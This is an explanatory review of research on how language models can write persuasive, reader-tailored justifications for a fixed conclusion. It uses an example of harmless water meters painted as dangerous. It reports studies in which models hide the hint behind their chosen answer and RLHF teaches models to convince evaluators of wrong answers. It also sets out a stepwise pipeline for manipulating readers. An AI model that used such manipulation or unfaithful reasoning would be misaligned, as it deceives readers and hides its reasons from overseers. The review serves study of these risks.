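# Persuading vulnerable audiences with motivated reasoning written by language models

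## What is motivated reasoning, and why would a persuader supply it?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. A smoker who hunts for flaws in a study of lung cancer is doing it, and so is a voter who decides a scandal is trivial after learning that it involves their own party. Psychologists have mostly studied it as something people do to themselves. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also supply such reasoning from outside. A persuader, meaning a person or group that uses a model to change what others believe or do, can have the model write reasons for a particular target, in whatever voice seems likely to work.

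People tend to conflate three questions, though answering yes to one doesn't answer the others. The first is whether a model itself reasons toward a conclusion when someone gives it a character who would want that conclusion. The second is whether arguments that a model writes to order change what people believe. The third is whether fitting an argument to its reader makes it more persuasive.

### Kunda's limit

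*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), gives the standard account. Kunda counted any wish about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. People with an accuracy goal want the correct answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential, for instance by telling people that they will have to defend their judgment to others. People then tend to think harder and rely less on first impressions. Political experiments often use party loyalty to create directional goals. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) describe one in which the researchers told participants where their party's leaders stood and warned them that they would have to justify their party affiliation.

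In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to justify the conclusion they want well enough to convince a dispassionate observer, and they believe it "only to the extent that reason permits". This limit is the part of the account that matters most for persuasion. To build their case, people search their memories for supporting facts and sometimes combine those facts into new theories. They don't notice that the search is lopsided, or that they could have argued the opposite if they had wanted to.

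The experiments that Kunda collected show that people's wishes bias their conclusions, but only within limits. In one, psychologists led extraverts and introverts to think that either extraversion or introversion was the useful trait. Both groups shifted their self-descriptions toward the useful trait, yet the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts rated themselves. In another, people read an article that made their own caffeine habits look unhealthy. They found it less convincing than other readers did and listed fewer strengths in its methods, but they still rated its strong methods above its weak ones. Kunda conceded that the evidence for a biased memory search was mostly indirect, and critics had long objected that people with different prior beliefs might reach such conclusions by ordinary updating, with no wish involved.

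People with a stake in an issue respond more to strong arguments than indifferent people do, even when they dislike the conclusion, so good reasons can also persuade people who don't want to be persuaded. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that asking people for reasons in favour of answers they had just given did not change their confidence, while asking for reasons against lowered it. Kunda took this to mean that people look for supporting reasons without prompting. If so, a persuader gains little by supplying reasons that readers would have thought of anyway, and more by supplying ones they would accept but would not have found themselves.

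### A market for justifications

Kunda described people reasoning on their own, but the philosopher Daniel Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, argued that other people supply much of the reasoning. Williams starts from Kunda's limit, which he calls the "rationalization constraint". For example, nobody can come to believe that the moon is made of cheese just because someone offers to pay them for it. A rationalization, in this sense, is information that someone creates or selects to support a belief that people want for reasons other than its truth, such as comfort or loyalty to a group. When many people want the same belief, others can produce rationalizations for it in return for money, status, or attention, which they can resell to advertisers.

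Neither the seller nor the buyer of a rationalization has to recognize it as one. If the buyer did, it would lose its value, because a reason the buyer knows to be bogus cannot justify anything. On Williams's account, most rationalizations therefore consist of accurate facts that have been selected and framed. Newspapers with Democratic readers give more coverage to Republican scandals, papers with Republican readers do the reverse, and both can do so without printing anything false. Studies of American newspapers also suggest that demand drives supply, because a paper's slant follows its readers' politics rather than its owner's. Williams called his account speculative, and people may also choose a like-minded paper because they sincerely trust it more, which would explain some of the evidence.

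The supply in such a market is limited because good rationalizations are hard to make. Williams compared their producers to defence lawyers, some of whom are much better than others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, write that language models have made the cost of producing arguments "trivial". If that is right, the size of the audience matters much less. A columnist needs thousands of readers who share a wish, because the work has to pay for itself. Someone who wants to believe that they have no drug problem (Williams's example) normally has to make their own excuses, but with a language model it could be worthwhile for a persuader to write them for that person alone.

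Models may therefore loosen Kunda's limit by supplying reasons that people would accept but would not have found themselves. People could then believe more of what they, or a persuader, would like them to believe. For this hypothesis to hold, the text has to be good enough to pass the reader's own check, and a shortage of reasons has to be what kept the reader from believing. Showing that models can produce text easily does not establish either condition.

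There is some evidence that supplied reasons change what people believe. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of how plausible the answers to 200 commonsense questions were. Model-written reasons for or against an answer shifted the ratings, even though people could draw on their own knowledge of these everyday matters. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which a model's deceptive explanations raised belief in false information. Neither result shows that supplied reasons loosen the limit on motivated reasoning, because that would require readers who wanted the conclusion and lacked only the reasons.

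Such readers may not need a persuader. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror (2026)*, a review, argues that people already come to chatbots as motivated reasoners, asking leading questions and often stopping at the first fluent answer that suits them. In effect, they ask the chatbot to justify their own views, then mistake its answer for an independent opinion.

Several points count against this. Williams thought that people mainly look for reputable sources, and being able to produce text easily does not give a source a good reputation. Language models also make rebuttals easier to write, by the same amount as the arguments they answer. Williams described an opposite tendency in a March 2026 essay, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits the essay with the word "technocratising". According to a summary by the news site Hvylya, Williams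 argues that language models shift public opinion away from populist narratives and back toward expert consensus. That could well be true of a chatbot answering someone's open question, but it may not apply to a model that a persuader has told what to conclude.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this openly, with relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The study treats coercion, which forcibly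 restricts a person's options, and nudging, which rearranges how a choice is presented, as separate categories.

Reasons written to support a chosen conclusion are hard to place in this scheme because they look just like rational persuasion, citing evidence and seeming to invite scrutiny. The persuader's hidden aim and the omitted facts may make them manipulative, but a reader can see neither. A persuader can even deceive using only true statements, which is called paltering. This counts as deception under the DeepMind definition, which requires a false belief but not a false statement.

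Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms of manipulation. It does a process harm whenever someone attempts it, because the attempt fails to respect the target's capacity to decide. It does an outcome harm only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Measuring how much beliefs changed does not show what process changed them, so the DeepMind group calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

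### The water meters

Suppose a town replaces its water meters with new ones that send their readings by radio. The meters are harmless, but a persuader wants residents to believe they are dangerous.

One resident cares about privacy. The persuader tells this resident that hourly readings show when a household is asleep or away, that the water company stores them, and that companies sometimes lose control of the data they store, so the meter puts the family at risk. Another resident worries about the health of two small children. The persuader doesn't mention data to this resident, and argues instead that the meter transmits from the other side of the bedroom wall and that nobody has followed children living beside this model for twenty years, so a parent shouldn't take the chance.

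Both texts are tailored justifications, which are arguments for a fixed conclusion written to suit a particular reader or group. Every step before the last could be true in both. The persuader chose the conclusion first, and would have kept it even if the facts about radio or data storage had been different.

Neither resident starts out wanting to believe that water meters are dangerous, and few people would. The persuader therefore has to appeal to a motive they already have, such as the wish to be left alone or to be a careful parent. This differs from Williams's market, where people want the conclusion before anyone argues for it. Experiments are needed to test whether appealing to an existing motive has the same effect as a wish for the conclusion itself.

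The author persona is the identity and outlook that the model writes from, such as a retired plumber who distrusts the water company, or a school nurse. The reader profile is what the model knows or infers about the person it is writing to, such as that one resident asks about data protection and another has a toddler. The two can vary independently, since the plumber can write to either resident. If a study changed both at once, researchers could not tell which one mattered.

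A persuader can give a model a persona through instructions or through post-training. Instructions are the simpler method. The model receives them as text before the conversation starts, so the same model can play a plumber in one conversation and a nurse in the next. Post-training is the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. It changes the model itself, so the persona can persist without a reminder. People use "persona-tuned model" for both, though the two need not behave alike. Costello and colleagues made a related comparison. They tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which further training had removed nearly all the safeguards, and an ordinary GPT-4o that had only instructions to persuade. Both raised belief in conspiracy theories, by amounts that did not differ significantly. But they were comparing safeguards, not personas, and the persona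 may matter, since Pate and colleagues found that models without one fail to reproduce human motivated reasoning.

### Points, standard deviations and percentage points

Suppose a researcher asks residents how confident they are, from 0 to 100, that the meters are dangerous, then shows them the privacy text and asks again. A resident who goes from 20 to 30 has moved 10 points but still thinks the meters are probably safe.

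In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked with a model that argued for it. Their average belief rose by 13.6 points, from about 55. The paper also reports this as a 25% change (13.6 divided by the starting level) and as 1.19 standard deviations, so the same result can look very different depending on the units.

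A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but the result depends heavily on who took part. These participants had all picked a theory they were unsure about, so their starting answers were close together, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. The 13.6-point rise therefore came to 1.19 standard deviations, a very large effect by the usual conventions of psychology. In a group with a standard deviation of 30 points, the same rise would come to 0.45 standard deviations. The rise took the average participant from undecided to leaning toward belief.

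When the model argued for the theory, 7% of participants moved 40 points or more toward it. When the model argued against it, 16% moved at least that far away. The difference between those shares is 9 percentage points, but it sounds bigger if described as large shifts being more than twice as common. The average changes in the two groups, 13.6 points up and 12.1 points down, did not differ significantly. However, an average doesn't show who moved. An average rise of 10 points in belief about the water meters could come from every resident growing slightly more wary, or from one resident in ten going from no belief to complete certainty.

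## Do language models reason toward a conclusion their persona would want?

A voter may excuse a scandal because they want to protect their party, but nobody can say with confidence whether a language model wants anything. Researchers therefore push a model toward one conclusion and check whether its reasoning shifts to support it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this without a persona in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint favouring one option, and had them write out their reasoning before answering.

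### One question, asked twice

Suppose a model has to choose which of four materials conducts heat best, and it picks A without a hint. The researchers then add a hint that the answer is B. They call the response motivated if the model switches to B and resistant if it stays with A. If the hint instead points to A and the model still picks A, they call the response aligned.

Motivated and aligned responses are easy to confuse, because in both the model picks the hinted option and gives reasons for it. They can be told apart only by checking how the model answers the same question without the hint. In one of the paper's examples, a model answered A to a science question, then switched to B when a tag in the text marked B as correct. In its reasoning, the model argued for B and never mentioned the tag. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, read this reasoning and wrongly judged that the tag had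 made no difference.

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on general knowledge, science, algebra and common-sense questions, using hints that pointed to a particular answer. One hint credited the answer to an expert, and another marked it with a tag. The "consistency" hint made it look as though the model had already chosen the answer, then asked it to explain its reasoning. It produced the most motivated responses, and the tag produced the fewest. The models resisted the hints most often on algebra, perhaps because they could work out the answer, and followed them more often on common-sense questions. If this pattern holds more widely, models will rationalize most readily on the less clear-cut, everyday questions that persuaders tend to care about.

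The researchers also compared two ways of detecting motivated responses. One used GPT-5-nano to assess the written reasoning. The other applied a probe to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe is a small program trained on labelled examples to predict from these numbers whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and more narrowly for Llama. Before the model had written anything, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text.

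The researchers could often predict a switch before the model had written any of the reasoning that supposedly led to it. Their probes scored between 65% and 82% at picking out motivated responses in advance, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. In one test on Qwen, a similar probe identified the option the hint favoured with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to little better than chance midway through, then rose to 95% near the end, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

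The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano is a small model and had only a written description of the task. The label "motivated" is also generous, because an expert's opinion is a decent reason to change an answer, and the consistency hint is close to an explicit request for a justification. The experiment shows that models will write reasons for an answer that came from elsewhere without mentioning its source. It doesn't show a directional goal, because nothing in the set-up gave the model a stake in B.

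### Giving the model a character

A persona might give a model a stake in a conclusion, but early work found a cruder effect, in which some personas lowered a model's test scores. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, told models to answer as one of 19 kinds of people, such as a religious person or a Trump supporter, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects from law to physics. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 rejected the idea that disability affects mathematical ability. Yet it scored 33% lower on average when answering as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one.

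Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, and in them the model typically cited the disability as the reason it could not answer. But even on college maths questions that both personas answered, the Trump supporter scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter, and the text contained no open stereotype that would have alerted a reader.

The personas would have no motive for these errors. For example, the religious persona's score on college chemistry fell by 69%, though a religious person has no reason to want the wrong answer in chemistry. The models in the study are also old. The most capable one, GPT-4-Turbo, showed a significant drop for 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5.

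Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a lawyer for one of the parties, or with no role. The models left out more of the facts when they wrote as a party's lawyer than when they wrote as a judge or with no role.

A summary can leave out facts without favouring either side, so Cho and colleagues took the share of facts favourable to the defence that each summary included and subtracted the share of unfavourable ones. When the model was given the role of defence lawyer, the difference was 1 or 4 percentage points in the defence's favour, depending on which model did the scoring. With no role, it was about 5, so by this measure the defence role did not tilt the model's choice of facts toward the defence. The assigned role did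 somewhat affect which parts of the court's legal reasoning the model included. Its summaries tilted 9 to 11 points against the defence when it wrote as a prosecutor, compared with 3 or 4 points when it wrote as a defence lawyer.

Human readers saw a much bigger difference. Three people with Swiss legal training checked a sample that included five criminal cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but said the same of fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. They may have noticed framing and emphasis, which a count of facts would miss.

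### Four political experiments, repeated on ten models

Pate and colleagues tested whether the cues that produce motivated reasoning in people also produce it in models without a persona. They gave ten models from five families the same information, cues and questions used in four political experiments with a total of 8,558 participants. They requested 3,574 responses from each model, with at least 44 in every condition (a version of an experiment with its own mix of cues).

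In the experiment on oil drilling and an immigration bill, human participants moved toward their party's position and rated its arguments as stronger only when the researchers described the parties as polarized. In the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, politicized information lowered support for the technologies, and warnings and corrections helped restore it.

To compare models with people, Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the ranking of conditions by the model's averages matches the ranking by human averages. Ignoring ties, tau is the number of pairs of conditions in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

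| Subject of the experiment | Conditions | Models with enough answers | Range of Kendall's tau | Significant positive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | 15 | 7 | −0.03 to 0.53 | 2 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | 12 | 4 | −0.02 to 0.50 | 0 |
| Oil drilling and an immigration bill | 26 | 4 | −0.26 to 0.31 | 1 |
| Tax cuts and an education bill | 20 | 7 | −0.02 to 0.22 | 0 |

In the best result, GPT-4o mini put roughly three-quarters of the pairs for the energy law in the human order. The median result was about 0.2, which means that about six pairs in ten were in the human order, compared with five by chance. No model followed the human pattern across the four experiments.

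The models' opinions also tracked their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. In one of the two experiments that measured both, the correlation (tau) between opinions and argument ratings was 0.79 for people and ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 for the models. In the other, it was 0.90 for people and ranged from 0.19 to 0.66 for the models. A model could rate the arguments for a policy as stronger without supporting the policy more strongly.

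Nearly half of the possible comparisons (18 of 40) are missing because models gave too few usable answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few in all four experiments. The gaps also followed a pattern. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to respond only in conditions with a directional cue, which matter most for this question. When the researchers asked five of the models to explain their reasoning before answering, the models answered far more often but matched the human pattern no better.

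A perfect match was impossible because some of the human averages come from fewer than 50 people and are noisy. It is also unclear how a reminder of party loyalty should affect a model that belongs to no party. Pate and colleagues therefore also gave some models personas made up of ten traits drawn from the original participants, including their party and ideology. No tau reached 0.24, and none was significant. However, they tested personas only in the experiment on fracking and nanotubes, which may be a poor place to look for partisan reasoning because models without personas had supported the technologies in almost every condition.

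Dash and colleagues (2025) reported human-like motivated reasoning in models assigned traits such as political affiliation and gender. Pate and colleagues contrast this with their own main result, but both results could be right if the persona, rather than the cue, produces the effect.

### Biased reasoning, imitation or obedience

Suppose a persuader tells a model to write as a retired plumber who distrusts the water company, then shows it a sound study that found the company's new meters harmless. The model writes that the study is worthless. The persona may have changed how the model weighs evidence, which would be biased reasoning. The model may instead be imitating how its training text portrays people like the plumber. Or it may have taken the persona as an instruction to argue against the company.

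Instruction-following could explain much of what Cho and colleagues found. They told the model playing the defence lawyer to summarize the arguments that supported the client and to rebut the likely counterarguments. They told the prosecutor to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. A model that followed these instructions would write different summaries for the two roles even if its reasoning had no bias. To separate the effect of the role from that of the instructions, researchers would need to instruct the defence lawyer to write a balanced summary.

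Obedience to instructions explains the results of Gupta and colleagues less well. They told ChatGPT-3.5 not to make stereotypical assumptions, and to treat the persona as being as competent as any other human, but neither instruction helped much. However, their original instructions also told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", so it may have been following that instruction at the expense of the others.

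If language models imitate personas, they should produce caricatures, because descriptions of a group exaggerate what sets it apart. Researchers have found plenty of these caricatures. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares models' simulated survey answers with real ones. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports that giving models more of a real user's online history made the simulated user more coherent but also more stereotyped and hostile. The distortion was worse for right-leaning users.

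Models don't always stay in character while they reason. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), models took on various personas to classify offensive posts. They sometimes spoke as the persona and sometimes described it from outside. A persona with no formal education wrote simpler explanations than one with a university education, and in one example it called a post only offensive where the educated persona called it hate speech. A persona can therefore change a model's verdict as well as its wording, but imitation could also explain this change.

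Some evidence looks more favourable to the idea that personas reason like people. Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, gave models a range of personality descriptions and had them judge whether one statement followed from another. The mix of answers was closer to the human mix than that of models without personalities. But the researchers used an algorithm to weight the personalities so that the mix would fit human answers, and a good match across a group does not show that any one persona reasons like the person it describes.

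The most direct test of biased reasoning is whether a persona changes what the model itself treats as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models historical personas such as Charles Darwin. They then used a probe to score false claims that people of the period believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On the probe's scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had the model assert each claim, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

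Llama 3.3 70B adopted the personas easily, but this had little effect on its representation of truth. After the researchers trained it on 300 in-character answers per persona, the period's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the scale, and the model maintained them just 14% of the time. It often retracted a claim while still speaking as the character. Instructions alone also left its representation of truth largely intact. The personas did have some effect, because false claims that the character would have believed scored as less false than other false claims on the same topics.

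More thorough training had a deeper effect. In Open Character Training, researchers write a short statement of a character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then train it further on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, Llama stood by the period's false beliefs 62% of the time and used them in later reasoning 70% of the time. Probe scores for these beliefs rose by 0.12, compared with 0.28 for false claims about historical atrocities in a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may measure plausibility rather than belief. Darwin also believed in the aether because of when he lived, so even the deeper change shows a model adopting its persona's beliefs rather than reasoning toward a conclusion the persona would want.

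In another experiment, reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The internal signals that normally separate fact from falsehood flipped back and forth as the model played each side. The paper attributes this to role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. A role may shift these signals more easily on a contested question than on settled physics, which would matter to a persuader, but neither experiment tested that.

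If a partisan persona made a model reason toward a preferred conclusion, the model would presumably give more ground to an ally than to an opponent. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave five models left-wing, centrist or right-wing personas, then varied what the user revealed about their identity and opinions. The persona substantially changed the model's starting position but had much less effect on how far the user then pulled the model to the left or right. This counts only weakly against biased reasoning, because a user's opinion isn't the same as evidence.

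Imitation and obedience therefore explain most of what researchers have measured, and biased reasoning is most plausible for personas that come from deep training. The balance could differ in other models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 personal attributes changed the answers of small open models before and after post-training. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effects of most attributes but weakened those of gender. When the researchers tried to predict one model's persona effects from the way training had changed another's, 40 of 42 attempts did worse than assuming that training had scaled every attribute's effect by the same factor. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful. A figure for ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a persona on a different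 model today.

### What a persuader needs

A model can write a single persuasive text just by following instructions, because the persuader has already chosen the conclusion. It can write that the meters are dangerous while its activations still represent the claim as false. Legally trained readers in the study by Cho and colleagues found o1's defence summaries one-sided, but the model may only have been following instructions. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, the ordinary GPT-4o that raised belief in conspiracy theories had also received only instructions to persuade.

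Imitation can help a persuader make text sound like a retired plumber, but it depends on what the model has learned about how plumbers talk. Caricature could spoil the effect for a real plumber, who may notice that the character is overdone, although a reader who shares the stereotype may not.

Biased reasoning would matter more in a long conversation, where the reader can push back and the persuader can't script every reply. A persona that gives up its claim when someone asks "are you sure?" will not persuade many people, and deep training made a large difference in that test (62% against 14%). But Sturgeon and colleagues did not tell their models to win the argument, as a persuader could, and that instruction might make a shallow persona hold to its claim just as firmly as a deeply trained one.

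A model that shows no motivated reasoning of its own offers only limited reassurance, because a persuader can still instruct it to argue for a chosen conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes look for an influence that the model's written reasoning leaves out. When a persuader orders an argument, the influence is in the instructions, which are visible to whoever runs the model but not to the reader.

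## How could a persona-tuned model produce tailored justifications?

A persuader can get one argument for a fixed conclusion by giving a model a single instruction. To produce a different argument for each reader, and defend it when the reader objects, the persuader has to choose the conclusion and who will appear to be speaking, learn something about the reader, draft several arguments, pick one, and then keep the conversation going. Canvassers and advertisers did all of this before language models existed, so the question at each step is what a model changes.

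### From conclusion to conversation

The conclusion comes first because it stays the same for every reader. In the water-meter example, each resident should end up thinking that the meters are dangerous. A model adds little at this step, except that it will usually argue a side that a hired writer might find distasteful. But weaker models don't always keep to the side they are given. Macko (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, asked 16 models for texts supporting or opposing six false stories. Most of the texts meant to support a story did so, but the texts meant to oppose one agreed with it about as often as they disagreed. Macko suspects that the wording of the requests favoured the stories. This failure would have hindered someone writing rebuttals more than someone spreading the stories.

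The author persona comes next. A human writer can usually manage a few convincing voices, while a model can write as a retired plumber, a school nurse and a hundred others, in several languages. But these personas may be caricatures, or too agreeable. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025), GPT-4 wrote comments as Reddit users discussing the 2016 US election. The comments were realistic, but the model created consensus more easily than dissent. That would hinder a persuader who wants to enter a community and disagree with it.

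The persuader then needs a profile of the reader. It can come from what the reader says, from records about them, or from guesses based on the groups they belong to. A canvasser at the door also makes such guesses, and can see clues such as a child's bicycle in the hall. A model can make these guesses for thousands of people at once, but it tends to fill gaps with invented details.

A model saves the most work in drafting. A human writer might draft two or three arguments and use the best, whereas a model can draft fifty at almost no cost. But those fifty may be much alike, which would leave less to choose between. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that the most heavily post-trained models give more consistent replies.

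A persuader with fifty drafts needs some way to tell which one will work. An experienced campaigner relies on judgment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* instead trained a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output. It learned from 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o about 707 political issues to predict how much each reply would change the person's belief, given the conversation so far. It could then choose among candidate replies. Few persuaders have data like that, and the rest may have to rely on their own judgment or on simulated readers.

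Finally, the reader may answer back. A leaflet can't respond to a resident who points out that phones also transmit by radio, and a canvasser can respond to only one household at a time. A model can respond to every resident, and each objection reveals more about what that resident cares about. But a model with a shallow persona may drop its claim when challenged, as the historical characters in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments often did. It may also contradict something it said earlier, or build on a wrong guess about the reader.

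### Guessing at a reader's reasons

A resident's age and politics don't reveal which motive a persuader should appeal to. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked on a related problem in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* to help models predict people's opinions and preferences more accurately, for uses such as survey research and personalization.

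The PB&J method starts with a person's demographic details and a few opinions they have already given. A model writes a plausible reason for each opinion, as the person might explain it. The method adds these reasons to the persona, which a model then uses to answer new questions on the person's behalf.

A psychological scaffold is a theory that guides the reasons a model writes. Scaffolds can use the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, basic values, such as security, or "primal world beliefs", such as whether the world is safe or enticing. For a man who was somewhat dissatisfied with his job, GPT-4 described paperwork crowding out the contact with people that he enjoyed when asked about life experiences, and cited a frustrated wish for achievement and independence when asked about values.

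The reasons modestly improved the predictions. Joshi and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from 750 Americans. Given demographic details and eight earlier opinions, GPT-4 predicted 49.6% of new answers correctly. Adding reasons based on primal world beliefs raised this to 54.4%. Reasons written without any psychological theory raised it to 53.7%, so most of the gain came from having reasons at all. The theories mattered more for predicting film ratings, where GPT-4 scored 35.3% at best without reasons, 24.8% with theory-free reasons, and 39.9% with reasons based on values.

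In a smaller test, 100 people explained their own answers. GPT-4 used these explanations to predict their other answers with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 46.7% using the best model-written reasons and 39.4% using none. The difference between the human and the best model-written reasons was not statistically significant. But Joshi and colleagues warn that the model may not have found people's real reasons, and they had no way to check in the main experiments. A wrong reason can still help with prediction if people who hold one opinion also tend to hold another.

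The model in this method starts with an opinion and produces a justification for it, much as people with a directional goal do in Kunda's account. A persuader would also have to connect a new conclusion to a motive the reader already has, which Joshi and colleagues did not test. Even with the best reasons, GPT-4 got nearly half of the survey answers wrong, so a persuader relying on similar guesses would often misjudge the reader.

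### Three ways to shape the model

A persuader can give a model written instructions, fine-tune it by continuing its training on chosen examples of a group's writing, or train it with rewards for persuading people.

| | Instructions | Fine-tuning on a group's writing | Post-training that rewards persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A description of the persona and the reader | Many examples of the group's writing | Reactions to many messages, from real or simulated readers |
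| Cost | Almost nothing | Low for a small model | High with real people, lower with simulated ones |
| Control | Easy to change, but the persona may not last | Strong on style, weak on the conclusion | Aimed at the effect on readers, with possible side effects |

Fine-tuning a model costs a little more than writing instructions for one. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) describes training a small open model on political replies from the social network X, so that it could write a user's next reply based on three earlier ones. Each version took about 100 minutes to train on one graphics processor. *When Detection Fails* (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which then charged $25 per million tokens (very roughly 750,000 words) to train GPT-4o and $3 to train a smaller version. The service was easy for non-technical users, but they could not see exactly how the training worked.

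A model fine-tuned on a group's text learns how its members write and what they tend to think. It doesn't learn to argue that water meters are dangerous unless the group already says so, so the persuader would still need to give it instructions for that. Fine-tuning and instructions are easy to combine, and *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) compared a model's imitations of partisan Reddit comments when it had fine-tuning only, instructions only, both or neither.

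*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting a model to fit its answers to a reader. Models first inferred from pairs of answers what kind of person would prefer each one. A small model was then taught to write for such people through examples in its instructions, fine-tuning, or preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All three improved the fit, and preference training worked best. Eight people also wrote 144 descriptions of users' needs, and judged that the model preference-trained with personas met those needs better than one preference-trained without them. But the study aimed to make answers more useful, for instance by not telling someone who doesn't drink to hire a bartender, so the same ranking may not hold for changing people's minds.

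Post-training can directly reward persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that this can make models substantially more persuasive. A persuader can fine-tune the model itself or use a reward model to choose among its replies. The second method also works with a closed model that the persuader can't alter. The expensive part is measuring the reactions of tens of thousands of people.

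Feedback from simulated readers costs less than feedback from real ones, and *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes training two small open models on it. The best results were gains in win rate over the original model of 7.5 points for social media posts and 4.9 points for election messages. The paper also reports increases in harmful behaviour, such as misrepresentation and disinformation. Because simulated audiences judged the messages, the gains do not show that real voters would have preferred them.

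An older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), suggests why rewarding approval might have such side effects. Models trained on an imperfect stand-in for correctness learned to convince human evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, correctness rose but approval rose only slightly or fell. On one task, the explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Someone arguing for a false conclusion might welcome a model that can make wrong answers convincing, though most developers would regard it as a failure.

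A persuader's choice of model affects their dependence on a provider more than their choice of method does. A company that runs a closed model can read the requests, change the model without notice or close the account. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and keep using the same version for years. The reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* was a version of GPT-4o, so even a persuader with an open model could depend on a provider for the reward model, which picks the arguments.

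### False news written for a particular reader

The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu et al., 2026) treats "audience-aware persuasion" as a category of misuse separate from generic fake news. Three studies have tested whether models can write it. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko et al., 2024) presents a collection of articles called PerDisNews. *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation* (Leite, Arora et al., 2025) presents a much larger one called AI-TRAITS. The third study, Macko's, extended the work to ten languages. Across the three studies, safeguards often failed to stop models from writing false news.

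| Study | Texts | Models | Languages | Intended readers | Main judges of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zugecova and colleagues | 2,268 | 6 | 1 | 7 groups | 3 models, with 5 people checking 109 texts |
| Leite and colleagues | About 1.6 million | 8 | 4 | 150 profiles | 1 model, tested against human labels |
| Macko | 17,280 | 16 | 10 | 2 groups, plus texts for no particular group | 3 models |

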